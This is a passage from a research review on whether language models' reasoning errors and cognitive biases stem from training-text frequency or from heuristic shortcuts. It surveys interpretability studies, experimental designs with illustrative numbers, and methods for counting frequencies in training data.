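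This skew could also come from arithmetic. Products and powers tend to begin with small digits whatever numbers go into them, so a model that multiplied the wrong numbers would also produce wrong answers with small leading digits. Errors that involve no arithmetic are therefore better evidence that the skew comes from the training text. When Llama 3.1 8B had to double the last number in a sequence ending in 1.81 and 8.26, it named 1.81 as the last number. It was much more accurate on this task when the last number had small digits than when it had large ones.

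Shao and colleagues used the logit lens to find where the preference arises. This technique scores the state after an intermediate layer with the final output vectors, as if the model had stopped there, which is possible because the states after each layer all have the same length. When the model was uncertain, the digit 1 had little advantage in the middle layers and a strong one in the last few. When 1, 3 and 6 were equally probable at some intermediate layer, 1 gained fastest in the layers that followed.

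Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward part, which contains the neurons. In the late layers, the model's digit preferences followed the feed-forward part much more closely than the attention part. Shao and colleagues scored how strongly each neuron favoured each digit, and the summed scores correlated at 0.949 with digit frequencies in the OLMo text. This correlation compares only ten digits, and many different skews towards small digits would correlate highly with one another. The neuron analysis also included Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral models, for which the OLMo text is only a stand-in for the training data.

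Finally, Shao and colleagues switched off the 0.01% of neurons that most favoured the digit 1, and only while the model was writing digits. They did this in four models on the four tasks that take several steps. Qwen 2.5 7B had the most corrected answers:

| Task | Share of 1s, before and after | Problems corrected | Change in accuracy (points) | Problems newly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluating a function | 16.5% → 14.9% | 3.5% | +1.2 | 2.3% |
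| Solving a linear equation | 15.9% → 14.1% | 5.1% | +0.7 | 4.4% |
| Nearest whole-number root | 16.3% → 13.5% | 5.0% | −0.8 | 5.8% |
| Next term in a sequence | 14.1% → 12.4% | 4.7% | +1.3 | 3.4% |

The last column follows from the two before it. It is approximate because the paper's appendix gives slightly different accuracies, including a small loss on linear equations instead of a gain.

Switching off the neurons corrected between 0.18% and 5.05% of problems across the four models. Some of the corrections look like the removal of a stray 1. In one case, a model had miscopied 14100 as 14110 before it began to solve the equation, and it copied the number correctly once the neurons were off. But switching them off also spoiled nearly as many answers as it corrected, and sometimes more. Switching off random neurons for comparison would show how many of the corrections any small disturbance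 would have produced.

Mistral 7B's results on the root problems show most clearly that removing a frequency bias doesn't necessarily make a model's answers correct. The share of 1s fell from 21.6% to 10.7%, almost exactly the correct level, but accuracy stayed below 1%.

Shao and colleagues treat the corrections as evidence that these neurons cause some errors. They do not claim to have shown that the digit skew in the training text caused the neurons' preferences. Showing that would require training a model on altered text.

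### Common tokens in the early layers

The digit results suggest that frequency acts late, but other evidence suggests that it also acts in the early layers. The logit lens can be unreliable in early layers because intermediate states may not use the same format as the final one. A later method, the tuned lens, first learns a separate conversion for each layer. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) applied the tuned lens to four open models as they continued passages from Wikipedia.

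After the first layer of Pythia 6.9B, the top-ranked token was one of the ten most common tokens more than 75% of the time, compared with about a third of the time in the model's final predictions. Later layers replaced about 80% of these early guesses. Gupta and colleagues describe this as guessing from overall frequencies first, then refining the guess as context becomes available.

The researchers checked whether the lens itself had produced the pattern. Even when they cut the most common token's influence on the lens's training by a factor of 1,000, that token still dominated the predictions from early layers. But a lens trained to match the model's final output should predict common tokens whenever a state contains little information about the next token. The result may therefore reflect a lack of information in early states rather than early layers actively promoting common tokens.

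The two findings are compatible. Common words can rank highest in the early layers because the network has not yet computed any evidence against them, and late neurons can still add a bias toward some digits when several seem about equally likely.

### Whether rare tokens need a different procedure

A neuron that matters most for one kind of token is easy to mistake for a separate mechanism. *Distributed Specialization* (2025) describes a search for last-layer neurons whose removal most harms predictions of rare tokens. The search excluded the very rarest tokens because their results were inconsistent.

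In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested whether such differences amount to different computations. They had five Pythia models, with up to 1.4 billion parameters, copy a token from earlier in the prompt. After "A B C D … A B C", for example, the right continuation is D. They drew the tokens from four frequency bands and used an automated method to find the circuit for each band, meaning the set of connections in the network that the task needed.

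Circuits found with rare tokens also worked on common ones, and vice versa, although the circuits looked different and those for rare tokens were larger. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most frequency bands were enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The method could detect real differences. In small networks trained to switch between copying from the prompt and answering from memory, depending on a cue, it found different circuits with different functions.

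This suggests that, at least for copying, frequency doesn't change the procedure. Copying is a favourable case, though, because the prompt contains the whole answer, so a prior has little influence. The test could also miss very small differences, and it didn't cover specialization within a single component.

### Facts that a model fails to produce

Factual questions leave more room for a prior. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (Ruscio and Thompson, 2026) tested each of eight Llama, Qwen and Mistral models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on 500 such questions and studied the cases where the correct answer's first token did not get the highest score. The figures here come from the corrected version of the paper, which fixes an error that distorted the final state and withdraws the earlier claim that different models fail in different ways.

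Ruscio and Thompson split the final state into its average over all the questions and the deviation for a particular question. This splits the correct token's lead over its strongest rival in the same way:

total lead = baseline lead + question-specific lead

The baseline lead depends only on the average state, and the question-specific lead depends on the rest of the state. Suppose the answer is "Ghent" but a model says "London". If the baseline lead of "Ghent" over "London" is −2 and the question-specific lead is +1.5, the total is −0.5. The question-specific lead favours "Ghent", but is too small to offset the baseline. Without the baseline, the model would say "Ghent". If the question-specific lead is −1 instead, the total is −3, and the model would say "London" even without the baseline.

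In the eight models, the baseline favoured the wrong token in 67% to 82% of failures. The correct token's average baseline lead was between −1.1 and −2.0, or odds of roughly 3 to 1 up to 8 to 1 against it. This is partly a selection effect, because a token chosen by mistake is likely to have had a higher baseline score. Baseline scores also correlated with the logarithm of token frequency at 0.50 to 0.57, so frequency accounts for about a quarter to a third of their variation.

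Ruscio and Thompson then edited the final state and checked whether the correct first token was the model's top prediction. An answer's "support" is how far the state points along that answer's output vector.

| Edit to the final state | Failures in which the correct first token won |
|---|---|
| Random change, same size as removing the frequency direction | 0.5–2.1% |
| Remove the frequency direction | 1.7–5.4% |
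| Set support for the wrong answer to the level typical of rivals in successes | 2.6–7.6% |
| Set support for the correct answer to the level typical of successes | 83–92% |

Removing the frequency direction moved the models' choices towards rarer tokens. It also improved the correct answer's position more than a random change did, for example by 1.07 in Qwen 2.5 3B, which nearly triples the odds. Frequency therefore causally affects which token the model chooses. But the correct answer still lost almost every time, so most of these failures resemble the second "Ghent" case more than the first. In five newer Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters, removing the direction recovered only 0.7% to 1.1% of answers, no more than a random change did. Raising the correct answer's support recovered 47% in the smallest model and 85% in the largest.

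The 83–92% in the last row of the table doesn't by itself show why support for the correct answer was low. A researcher has to know the correct answer to raise support for it, and enough extra support would overcome any disadvantage, including one due to frequency. The stronger evidence is that neither removing the frequency direction nor adjusting the rival's support helped much.

Ruscio and Thompson also examined 18 to 45 questions per model that the model answered correctly in one format but not in another. The answer was equally common in both cases, so its frequency can't explain the difference. When they copied the internal state from the successful format into the failing one about three-quarters of the way through the network, the correct first token became the model's top prediction in 56% to 89% of cases. Copying the state from a different question had this effect in at most 12%.

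Frequency may still partly explain why support for the correct answer is weak. Models learn less about people and things that their training text rarely mentions, as GPT-4's errors on birthdays showed. In that case, rarity would weaken support for the correct answer without adding support for the wrong one, and removing the frequency direction could not supply the missing knowledge.

### From single tokens to whole answers and judgments

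These edits concern one token, and a correct first token often isn't enough to make the whole answer correct. When Ruscio and Thompson raised the correct answer's support and let the eight main models finish writing, the first token was right in 83% to 93% of the earlier failures, but the whole answer was right in only 31% to 38%. Some first tokens begin more than one name, so a model pushed towards "New" might continue with the wrong city.

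Gupta and colleagues found that when models answered correctly, the first token of a multi-token answer took the most layers to emerge. In Pythia 6.9B, the first, second and third tokens of a three-token answer reached the top rank around layers 27, 20 and 12, respectively. Producing the first token may therefore be the hard part of recalling a fact. But forcing the model to output that token doesn't give it the knowledge that would normally have produced the token.

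The frequency direction also reflects only how common a token is overall, while many of the errors in earlier sections depended on what was common in a particular context. A model prefers "own" to "owl" at the end of "building a bridge of their" mainly because of the words before it. In Ruscio and Thompson's terms, that preference would mostly belong to the question-specific part, mixed in with the evidence from the coded letters, so removing the frequency direction would leave it largely intact. The low recovery rates are therefore evidence against overall token frequency as the main cause of these factual errors, but not against the wider claim that models favour familiar sentences and tasks.

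The gap is wider for judgment biases, because none of these studies examined the conjunction fallacy, anchoring or base-rate neglect. In the Linda problem, a model may only have to write "1" or "2", and the overall frequency of those tokens cannot explain why it would prefer the option that mentions feminism. Any effect of familiar wording would have to arise earlier, while the model is processing the two descriptions.

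The closest evidence concerns preferences among answer labels. On multiple-choice questions, Gupta and colleagues found that the middle layers of Pythia 6.9B had already moved the valid letters to the top ranks and somewhat favoured "A". When the model judged whether a text was positive or negative, "positive" was ahead of "negative" on average until the last layer. Such a default could contribute to the order effects that persist in newer models, but the researchers did not check whether the favoured labels were more common in the training text.

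## Experiments that separate frequency from heuristics

No one has traced a judgment bias such as the bat-and-ball error to its source inside a network, so most of the evidence has to come from changing the question and seeing how the wrong answers change.

### What each explanation predicts

The predictions are clearest for two hypothetical models, one that uses only the subtraction shortcut on bat-and-ball problems and one that has only a frequency prior.

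| Change to the problem | Pure heuristic | Pure frequency prior |
|---|---|---|
| New wording, same structure | Errors stay the same if the wording still invites the shortcut | Errors change with how familiar the new wording is |
| New structure, equally common answers | Errors disappear if the shortcut no longer gives a wrong answer | Errors stay the same, unless the new structure is itself more or less common |
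| Invented words in place of real ones | Errors stay, because the numbers are the same | Errors tied to familiar words disappear, while those tied to common answers remain |
| Which wrong answer appears | The result of the shortcut, even if it is a rare number | A common answer, even if no shortcut leads to it |

The exception after "unless" in the second row is hard to rule out in practice. Besides deleting "more than" from bat-and-ball problems, Hagendorff and Fabi removed the traps from two other types of problem. One type asks how long 100 machines need to make 100 widgets if 5 machines make 5 widgets in 5 minutes. When they broke up the run of matching numbers, GPT-3 answered 86% correctly. In the other type, about a growing patch of moss, deleting "doubles" raised its score to 98%. Few errors remained, as the heuristic explanation predicts. But the new problems, like plain subtraction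 problems, are probably also more common in text than the originals, so task frequency could explain the improvement too.

The choice of wrong answer is often more informative than the error rate. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation*, tested Jev, a model that gives a probability for each option on a list and writes no reasoning. They sorted its answers into correct ones, lures (the answers a shortcut would give) and other errors. If most errors are lures, the model is drawn to the shortcut, whereas errors spread over the other wrong options are more likely to be noise.

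Yang and colleagues' clearest case is a set of games in which two players each choose one of three actions, and a table lists the payoffs for every combination. In one game, action C had the highest average payoff for Jev, 77.7. But the opponent had one action that was always best for itself, and against that action Jev would get 83 from B and only 62 from C, so B was the correct choice. Jev gave C a probability of 0.79. In games like this, Jev chose the correct action 28% to 37% of the time and the action with the highest average payoff 53% to 71% of the time, while random choice would select each action about 33% of the time. They generated the payoffs at random, so neither memorized games nor a preference for common numbers explains the pattern.

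The same model picked the correct answer to 99% of the cognitive reflection problems. It was also right on 96% of control versions in which the tempting answer was correct, so it had not merely learned to avoid tempting answers.

### A worked design

An experiment can test both explanations if it independently varies the shortcut and how often the tempting number appears in training text. The problems can follow *Adieu Bias*, a study of French speakers that uses quantities instead of prices. In one problem, a park holds 140 adults and children, with 100 more adults than children. The correct number of children is 20, but the tempting answer is 40.

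Psychologists usually make a control version of the bat-and-ball problem by deleting the words "more than". In *Cognitive Reflection, Decision Biases, and Response Times*, for example, a magazine and a banana cost 290 cents together and the magazine costs 200, so the banana costs 90. Subtraction now gives the right answer, so a preference for common numbers would improve accuracy instead of reducing it. A test of frequency needs a control in which the tempting number is still wrong but nothing in the problem suggests it. *Overconfidence in the Cognitive Reflection Test* describes controls of this kind for people. The control problems have a similar structure to the originals, but no answer comes immediately to mind.

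The park problem can provide one:

| | Common tempting number (70) | Rare tempting number (72) |
|---|---|---|
| With the shortcut | 245 people, 175 more adults than children | 252 people, 180 more adults than children |
| Without the shortcut | 245 people, six times as many adults as children | 252 people, six times as many adults as children |

Both problems on the left have 35 children, and both on the right have 36. A matching pair with 238 people has 34 children and a tempting number of 68, so the rare numbers, 68 and 72, also average 70. This neighbouring-numbers control comes from the counting experiments.

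In these problems, the tempting number is always twice the correct one, which limits the choice of numbers. If the tempting number is 80, the correct answer is 40, which is also unusually common, so the model might give it for that reason. Of the twelve common numbers that McCoy and colleagues found, only 20, 30, 50 and 70 have whole-number halves that are not also on the list.

The outcome to measure is how often a model gives the tempting number. These rates are invented, and the ones without a shortcut are higher than a real test would probably find:

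| Model | Shortcut, common | Shortcut, rare | No shortcut, common | No shortcut, rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure heuristic | 50% | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| Pure frequency prior | 25% | 10% | 25% | 10% |
| Mixture in which both affect every answer | 75% | 50% | 25% | 10% |
| Mixture in which each takes half the answers | 37.5% | 30% | 17.5% | 10% |

A logistic regression summarizes the four rates. Let S be 1 when the problem has the shortcut and F be 1 when the tempting number is common, with both 0 otherwise. If p is the chance of the tempting answer, then

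log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b₁S + b₂F + b₃(S × F)

For the pure heuristic, only b₁ differs from zero, because the shortcut multiplies the odds of the tempting answer by 9, from 1:9 to 1:1. For the pure prior, only b₂ differs from zero, because a common number multiplies those odds by 3, from 1:9 to 1:3. The interaction term, b₃, which measures how the two influences combine when both are present, is zero in both cases.

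In the first mixture, the influences multiply. The shortcut and a common number together raise the odds 27 times, from 1:9 to 3:1, or 75%, and b₃ is again zero. In the second mixture, a common number multiplies the odds by 1.9 without the shortcut but only by 1.4 with it, so b₃ is log(1.4/1.9), or about −0.31. A positive b₃, as with rates of 75%, 50%, 10% and 10%, would suggest that frequency matters mainly after the shortcut has produced a candidate number.

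These conclusions depend on measuring effects in odds. In the first mixture, a common number adds 25 percentage points with the shortcut and 15 without it, which looks like an interaction even though b₃ is zero. In the second mixture, it adds 7.5 points with or without the shortcut, which looks like no interaction. *Non-significant p-values?* explains that converting a logistic model back to probabilities creates interactions that the model itself does not contain.

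Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect*, found the same problem in data from people, who tend to judge a statement as truer if they have seen it before. Repetition usually had the largest effect on ambiguous statements when measured in percentage points, but the effect could be the same for all statements on a probit scale, which stretches the ends of the range much as log-odds do. Researchers should therefore choose the scale before seeing the results. Log-odds suit a frequency prior because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by the strength of the evidence.

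Interactions also take a lot of data to detect. An 80% chance of detecting the −0.31 interaction in the second mixture would require about 2,200 problems in each of the four conditions. Detecting the threefold effect of frequency in the problems without a shortcut would take only about 110 per condition. Both figures assume independent answers, so running one prompt hundreds of times would not be enough.

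### Measuring how common something is

The design also requires an estimate of how often the tempting number occurs in training text, and the simplest estimate is a count in an open text collection. *Infini-gram* (2024) describes an index that can count any string of words in collections such as C4, the Pile and Dolma. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024) used this index to count numbers in Dolma, searching with a space on each side of the number so that "70" would not match part of "1970".

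A frequency count may come from text the model wasn't trained on, since most companies don't publish their training data. The search may also match unrelated text or miss relevant text. When McCoy and colleagues searched C4 for names of shift ciphers, the matches included a gene called ROT2. They considered searching for coded words instead, but one coded form of "stop" is "rsno", which matched an abbreviation for the Royal Scottish National Orchestra. They removed false matches by hand, but still had to assume that the number of worked examples of a cipher rises with the number of times it is mentioned. They also warned that the count for alphabetical sorting may be too low, because writers may not mention alphabetical order when it is the default.

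Frequency also depends on the unit counted, since a rare word can consist of common tokens. *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* (2024) therefore measures the frequency of words, tokens and letters separately.

A larger problem is that a number's overall frequency can differ from its frequency in context. Suppose "70" appears 1,000,000 times in a collection and "72" appears 400,000 times, but after the words "there are" the counts are 6,000 and 5,000. Then 70 is 2.5 times as common as 72 overall, but only 1.2 times as common after "there are". A researcher who used the overall counts to predict how a model completes "there are" would expect a large effect and might take a small one as evidence against the frequency explanation.

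Longer contexts are more relevant, but most never occur in any collection, so their count is zero. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) therefore uses up to four preceding words, and fewer when the longer string is missing. Contexts this short omit much of the preceding text, and according to *Infini-gram*, conventional counts of this kind predict the next token correctly only 29% of the time.

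A separate language model such as GPT-2 can score how likely any full sentence is, even one that nobody has written. But its score reflects everything it has learned, which might include the shortcut. If GPT-2 also tends to subtract, it will score 70 as a likely answer to the park problem, and an error caused by the shortcut will look like an effect of frequency. Scoring the number in a neutral sentence reduces this risk but leaves out most of the context. McCoy and colleagues used this method for single words, scoring each one with GPT-2 in the sentence "The word is …".

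Researchers do not need to guess which text a model was trained on when its training data is public. *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* counted whole numbers of up to six digits in the Pile, the dataset used to train the models it tested. *Pythia* (2023) counted terms only in the text that each saved version of a model had already been trained on. Researchers can then check whether accuracy on a number rises as the model is trained on more examples of it.

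Even a complete copy of the training text can give slightly wrong counts, because training software cuts documents into fixed-length pieces. Two neighbouring words may end up in different pieces, so the model isn't trained on them together. *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (2024) therefore counts strings after the documents are cut, and *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) counts within the training batches of OLMo, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2).

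Researchers can also start from a model's answer and search the training data for its wording. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, built a tool that takes an OLMo model's answer and finds passages that appear word for word in the model's 4.6 trillion tokens of training data, in about 4.5 seconds. When one model solved a competition problem, the tool found a line of its calculation in the post-training data. The line showed that there are 210 ways to choose 4 things from 10. Liu and colleagues warn that such a match does not show that the matching document caused the answer.

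Finding no match also proves little. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that renaming the variables in a piece of code broke it into short fragments that matched many documents, so the true source no longer ranked first. For the same reason, a search for the Linda problem would probably miss many retellings that use another name.

Influence functions estimate how much each training document affected a particular answer, so they address causation more directly. Liu and colleagues thought they required too much computation for trillions of tokens, but Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) describes researchers using them to study where an open model's social reasoning came from.

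A researcher could now run the park problems on a newer model trained to reason and look up the relevant counts for its pretraining text. Ai2 (2025) released Olmo 3, which includes a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, along with its training data. *The COUNT* (2026) has since released counts of word strings for the full pretraining text, Dolma 3.

### What else varies with frequency

According to *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026), round numbers, common dates and small whole numbers dominate the numbers in ordinary text. An apparent effect of frequency may therefore come from the numbers' size, roundness or ease of calculation.

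Comparing each common number with its neighbours controls for size. Without such a control, even measurements inside a network are hard to interpret. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* argues that models have noisier representations of rare numbers because training includes fewer examples of them. *Same Geometry, Opposite Noise* (2026) measured the representations of 26 numbers in three models and found that the common ones varied more, though this may be a different kind of noise. Variability and frequency had correlations of 0.83 to 0.85, but the common numbers in such a set are probably also the small ones, so size could account for some of the correlation.

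Simplicity is harder to control, because 70 is easier to calculate with than 72. One check is to give the model 245 − 175 and 252 − 180 as bare subtractions. If it gets both right equally often, a difference on the park problems is unlikely to come from the arithmetic. Another check is to use numbers that are common but not round, such as 24, 52 and 365, which appear in text about hours, weeks and days. An effect that appeared only for round numbers would suggest a preference for roundness.

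Answers with more tokens offer more chances for error, so common and rare answers should have the same number of tokens in the tested model's tokenizer. Token count matters especially for invented words, because a string such as "4l5i" probably splits into several unusual tokens, which makes the question longer and rarer as well as less meaningful.

Statistical adjustment can help with whatever the design leaves uncontrolled, as in the cipher regression, but only up to a point. When two predictors rise and fall together, a regression can't tell which one matters. The usual warning sign is the variance inflation factor,

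VIF = 1 / (1 − R²)

where R² is the share of one predictor's variation that the other predictors account for. At an R² of 0.9 the factor is 10, and the uncertainty of the estimate is about three times what it would be if the predictors were unrelated. McCoy and colleagues treated values below 5 as acceptable. Their article-swapping task, which they had to rerun in new versions, had values above 10.

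Memorized test items can push results in either direction, since a model may have read the wrong answer, the right one or both. Changing a puzzle's numbers prevents the model from reciting an answer, but the puzzle's form is still familiar. Jiang and colleagues generated the problems for their token-bias tests from lists of names, jobs and events, so that a model might know each part but would not have seen the combination. When they replaced the horses in a well-known puzzle about racing twenty-five horses with bunnies, GPT-4 and Claude did significantly worse. With an open model, a researcher can also search the training text for each item.

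Multiple-choice tests add another source of bias because the answer labels differ in frequency. *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG* (2024) counted "c)" about 21 million times in the Pile and "d)" about 11 million times, and "a)" was more common than either. Rotating the answers among the labels and averaging the results removes the advantage of the more common labels.

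Post-training can reverse a frequency effect. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* measured how well models' probabilities matched the numbers in a prompt. Before post-training, models did worse when one number was much more common in text than the other, but after instruction training they did better in such cases. A study that pooled both kinds of model could therefore find no effect.

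### Changing the training text

Even a well-controlled study of a trained model only shows that errors vary with frequency. To show that frequency causes them, researchers have to train models on texts that differ only in frequency. Krestnikov (2026) did this with small models and mathematical problems in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*.

Some solutions in the training text were correct, and others followed a false rule. For example, the false rule for expanding brackets turned a(b + c) into ab + c, so 3(2x + 5) became 6x + 5. The rule was coherent, meaning it worked the same way on every problem of that type. After training, Krestnikov gave each model pairs of solutions to new problems, one correct and one following the false rule, and recorded which one the model assigned the higher probability.

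| Share of training solutions that followed the false rule | Pairs in which the model preferred the false solution |
|---|---|
| 50% | 53% |
| 60% | 72% |
| 70% | 85% |
| 80% | 90% |

Each figure averages four training runs of a model with 3.5 million parameters. Because only the proportions changed, the experiment gives stronger evidence of causation than a correlation with web counts. The model also applied the procedure to new problems, so frequency can affect which rule a model learns as well as which answer it recalls.

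A model that reproduced the proportions perfectly would give the false solution a probability of 60% and the correct one 40%, so it would prefer the false one in every pair. The small models preferred it in only 72% of pairs, perhaps because they had learned both rules imperfectly. The 72% therefore does not mean that they exaggerated a 60% majority.

Comparing a correct solution with one error at a time can be misleading when errors take many forms. Suppose half the training solutions are correct and the rest are split evenly among ten different errors. A model that copied these proportions would give the correct solution a probability of 50% and each error 5%. The correct solution would be more probable in every comparison, although the model had no preference for correct answers. Krestnikov therefore also compared the correct solution's probability with the total probability of all possible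 errors. For a model with 86 million parameters trained on equal amounts of correct solutions and random errors, the correct solution was more probable in 87% of pairs but had 59% of the combined probability. An earlier version of the paper used some of the pairwise results as evidence that models favour truth because it is easier to compress, but the revised version withdraws that argument.

The 59% result also shows that frequency isn't the only factor. Correct solutions had a modest advantage over equally common random errors, but no advantage over an equally common false rule that was coherent. Models apparently find it harder to learn errors that they cannot predict from the problem.

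These models are thousands of times smaller than commercial ones, about which Krestnikov makes no claims. When the correct rule and the coherent false one had equal shares, models with up to 3 billion parameters also showed no preference between them, but Krestnikov varied the shares only in the smallest models.

The same method could test the bat-and-ball error. Researchers could train models on word problems that all use the same numbers, varying the ratio of plain subtraction problems to "more than" problems. If task frequency produces the shortcut, models trained on more plain subtraction should give the tempting answer more often. If the tempting answer remained just as common when plain subtraction was rare, the shortcut would need another explanation, perhaps that subtraction is easier to learn.

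### Evidence of a procedure inside the network

Different procedures can produce the same wrong answers, so testing the steps separately can narrow the possibilities without access to a network's internals. Yang and colleagues asked Jev to predict its opponent's action in a separate question, and it was right 90% of the time. But it chose correctly in only 32% of the games where its prediction was right, compared with 35% of those where the prediction was wrong, so it apparently didn't use such predictions when choosing. When the prompt stated the opponent's action, Jev's accuracy rose to between 97% and 99%. Yang and colleagues say their claim is about what Jev does, not how it works internally.

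Finding the shortcut's steps in the model's internal state would be stronger evidence. In the park problem with 245 people, a model that uses the shortcut has to calculate 245 − 175 = 70. But finding 70 would not be enough, because the correct method can also calculate 70 before halving it to get 35.

Changing the intermediate result would be more informative. Suppose a researcher finds the part of the state that carries the 70 and replaces it with the corresponding part from a problem where the subtraction gives 52. The two explanations, and the correct method, then lead to different answers:

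- If the model uses the shortcut, it should answer 52.
- If it uses the correct method, it should answer 26.
- If it says 70 only because 70 is a common number, it should still say 70.

For the error to count as attribute substitution, the components that produce it should also perform the subtraction in plain subtraction problems. Disabling them should prevent the tempting answer in the park problem and disrupt ordinary subtraction, while leaving unrelated tasks mostly intact. The result should also hold for rare numbers and unfamiliar objects. Removing the frequency direction would be a complementary test, because the model should still give the tempting answer if that answer came from subtraction.

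Such evidence would show what the model does, but not why it learned to do it. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* examined how OLMo recalls relations between pairs of things, such as a country and its capital. For some relations, a simple linear formula describes how the model gets from one to the other, and using that formula to edit the model's state changes its answer as intended. The formulas worked consistently well only for relations whose pairs appeared together often enough in the training text. A clean procedure inside a network can therefore be a result of frequency.

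## Limits of both explanations and whether they compete

If a bias comes from what was common in pretraining text, a model should show it as soon as pretraining ends. But some biases hardly appear at that point and become clear only after developers train the model to follow instructions.

### Biases that appear after pretraining

Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Instructed to Bias*, compared pretrained models with post-trained versions from the same families on three human biases:

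- **Certainty effect.** People tend to prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. When both chances are four times as high, many switch to the $3,000, which is now certain, although the other option is still worth more on average ($3,200).
- **Decoy effect.** An option becomes more popular when someone adds a third option that is clearly worse than it.
- **Belief bias.** If all diamonds are gems and some gems are transparent, it doesn't follow that some diamonds are transparent, but many people accept the argument because they believe its conclusion.

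The bias score is how often a model chose the option the bias favours with the trigger, minus how often it did so without the trigger. A model that chose that option 90% of the time with the trigger and 70% without would score 0.20. A negative score means the trigger shifted the model's choices in the opposite direction from people's.

| Bias | GPT-3, before → after | T5, before → after | Mistral 7B, before → after |
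|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty effect | 0.00 → 0.67 | 0.09 → 0.17 | 0.03 → 0.29 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.00 → 0.21 | −0.03 → 0.50 | 0.01 → 0.26 |
| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.04 → 0.65 | 0.03 → 0.39 | 0.05 → 0.31 |
| Decoy effect, dearer option | −0.15 → −0.02 | 0.02 → −0.18 | 0.03 → 0.24 |
| Decoy effect, cheaper option | −0.17 → 0.08 | −0.15 → 0.20 | −0.05 → −0.03 |

All the certainty and belief scores rose, although T5's increase on the certainty effect was not statistically significant. The decoy results were mixed.

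A model can have a bias score near zero without judging well. In the decoy test, GPT-3 nearly always chose the last option, whatever it was, and a model that ignores the options can't respond to a decoy. Pretrained Mistral's certainty score rose from 0.03 to 0.31 when the prompt included a few examples of the answer format that used unrelated choices, such as a white or black shirt. That is as high as the post-trained version's score, so in this case pretraining was enough to produce the bias once the model could follow the question. The other pretrained models' scores stayed low even with examples.

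In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) compared the influence of pretraining and finetuning by swapping the instruction data of two open models, OLMo 7B and T5 11B. They trained each model on both sets of instructions, with three random seeds per combination, and scored the resulting twelve models on 32 biases. Models with the same pretraining should have similar scores if pretraining shapes biases most, and models trained on the same instructions should if the instruction data does.

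Pretraining affected the models' scores more than instruction data did. The average distance between two models' sets of scores was 1.18 when they shared pretraining and 1.33 when they did not. For instruction data, the figures were 1.24 and 1.28, close to those for random groups (1.25 and 1.27). The same pattern appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had trained.

These differences are small, and the scores were noisy. When the researchers retrained each model on its original instructions with a method that needs less compute, the new average scores correlated with the original ones at only 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5. The experiment suggests that biases depend heavily on something fixed before post-training. But OLMo and T5 differ in architecture and size as well as training text, so the experiment doesn't show that text frequency is responsible. Itzhak and colleagues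 say that the mechanism is unknown and list tokenization and data filtering among the candidates.

The frequency explanation could also extend to post-training. The 2023 study suggests that the biases may reflect how common similar questions and answers were in the instruction data. But nobody has counted those questions and answers, and without a count this version of the explanation fits a bias that appears in either phase of training. Neither study covers the long training on reasoning problems that newer models receive, but McCoy and colleagues found that o1 still did better on likely answers after such training.

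### Biases that change with the conversation

The training text is fixed once training ends, but a single earlier message can change how biased a model's answers are. Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs (2026), in *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, gave eight models, mostly from 2024, the same decisions in three conditions: with no earlier message, after a neutral message from a user, and after a message in which the user showed a bias. The study tested every combination of nine user biases and nine model biases, with 300 biased messages for each.

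Here are the average scores for four of the models, where 0 means no bias and 1 is the maximum:

| Model | No earlier message | Neutral message | Biased message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.350 | 0.436 | 0.401 |
| GPT-4o | 0.378 | 0.397 | 0.378 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.433 | 0.458 | 0.467 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.393 | 0.293 | 0.330 |

A neutral message raised the score in seven of the eight models, and a biased message raised it less in most of them. Weerasekara and colleagues suggest that an openly biased message triggers resistance that models learned in post-training, but they did not test this.

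A loss-averse message did not increase loss aversion more than other biases, which it should have done if models simply imitated the user. In Llama 3.1 8B, replacing the neutral message with a biased one lowered the score by 0.020 when the user's bias matched the one under test and by 0.026 when it didn't, a difference well within chance. The other models showed no effect of matching either. Only the planning fallacy, the habit of underestimating how long a task will take, rose consistently across the models, whichever bias the user had.

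As with anchoring, a fixed preference for common answers can't explain a change that comes from the prompt. Biased answers may be more common in text after some kinds of conversation than others, but that would fit Claude's fall as easily as Llama's rise. Using it to explain either would require independent counts of how often biased answers follow each kind of conversation.

Weerasekara and colleagues' scores also warrant caution because they average absolute values, so a model that moved in the opposite direction from people counted as just as biased as one that moved the same amount in the same direction. Their main text and appendix also describe different ways of calculating the score.

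### Why a human-looking error is weak evidence of a human-like process

The heuristic explanation relies on inferring a procedure from an error, but many procedures can lead to the same error. Probability judgments are an example. For any two events, P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) should be zero. Someone who gives 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.8 for these four probabilities gets −0.1. Ku and colleagues describe experiments in which the value calculated from GPT-4's judgments differed systematically from zero, much as it does for people.

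When GPT-4 repeatedly judged the probability of the same event, its answers also varied most for events of middling probability, as people's do. But judgments near 0% or 100% have little room to vary, so many noisy procedures would produce this pattern.

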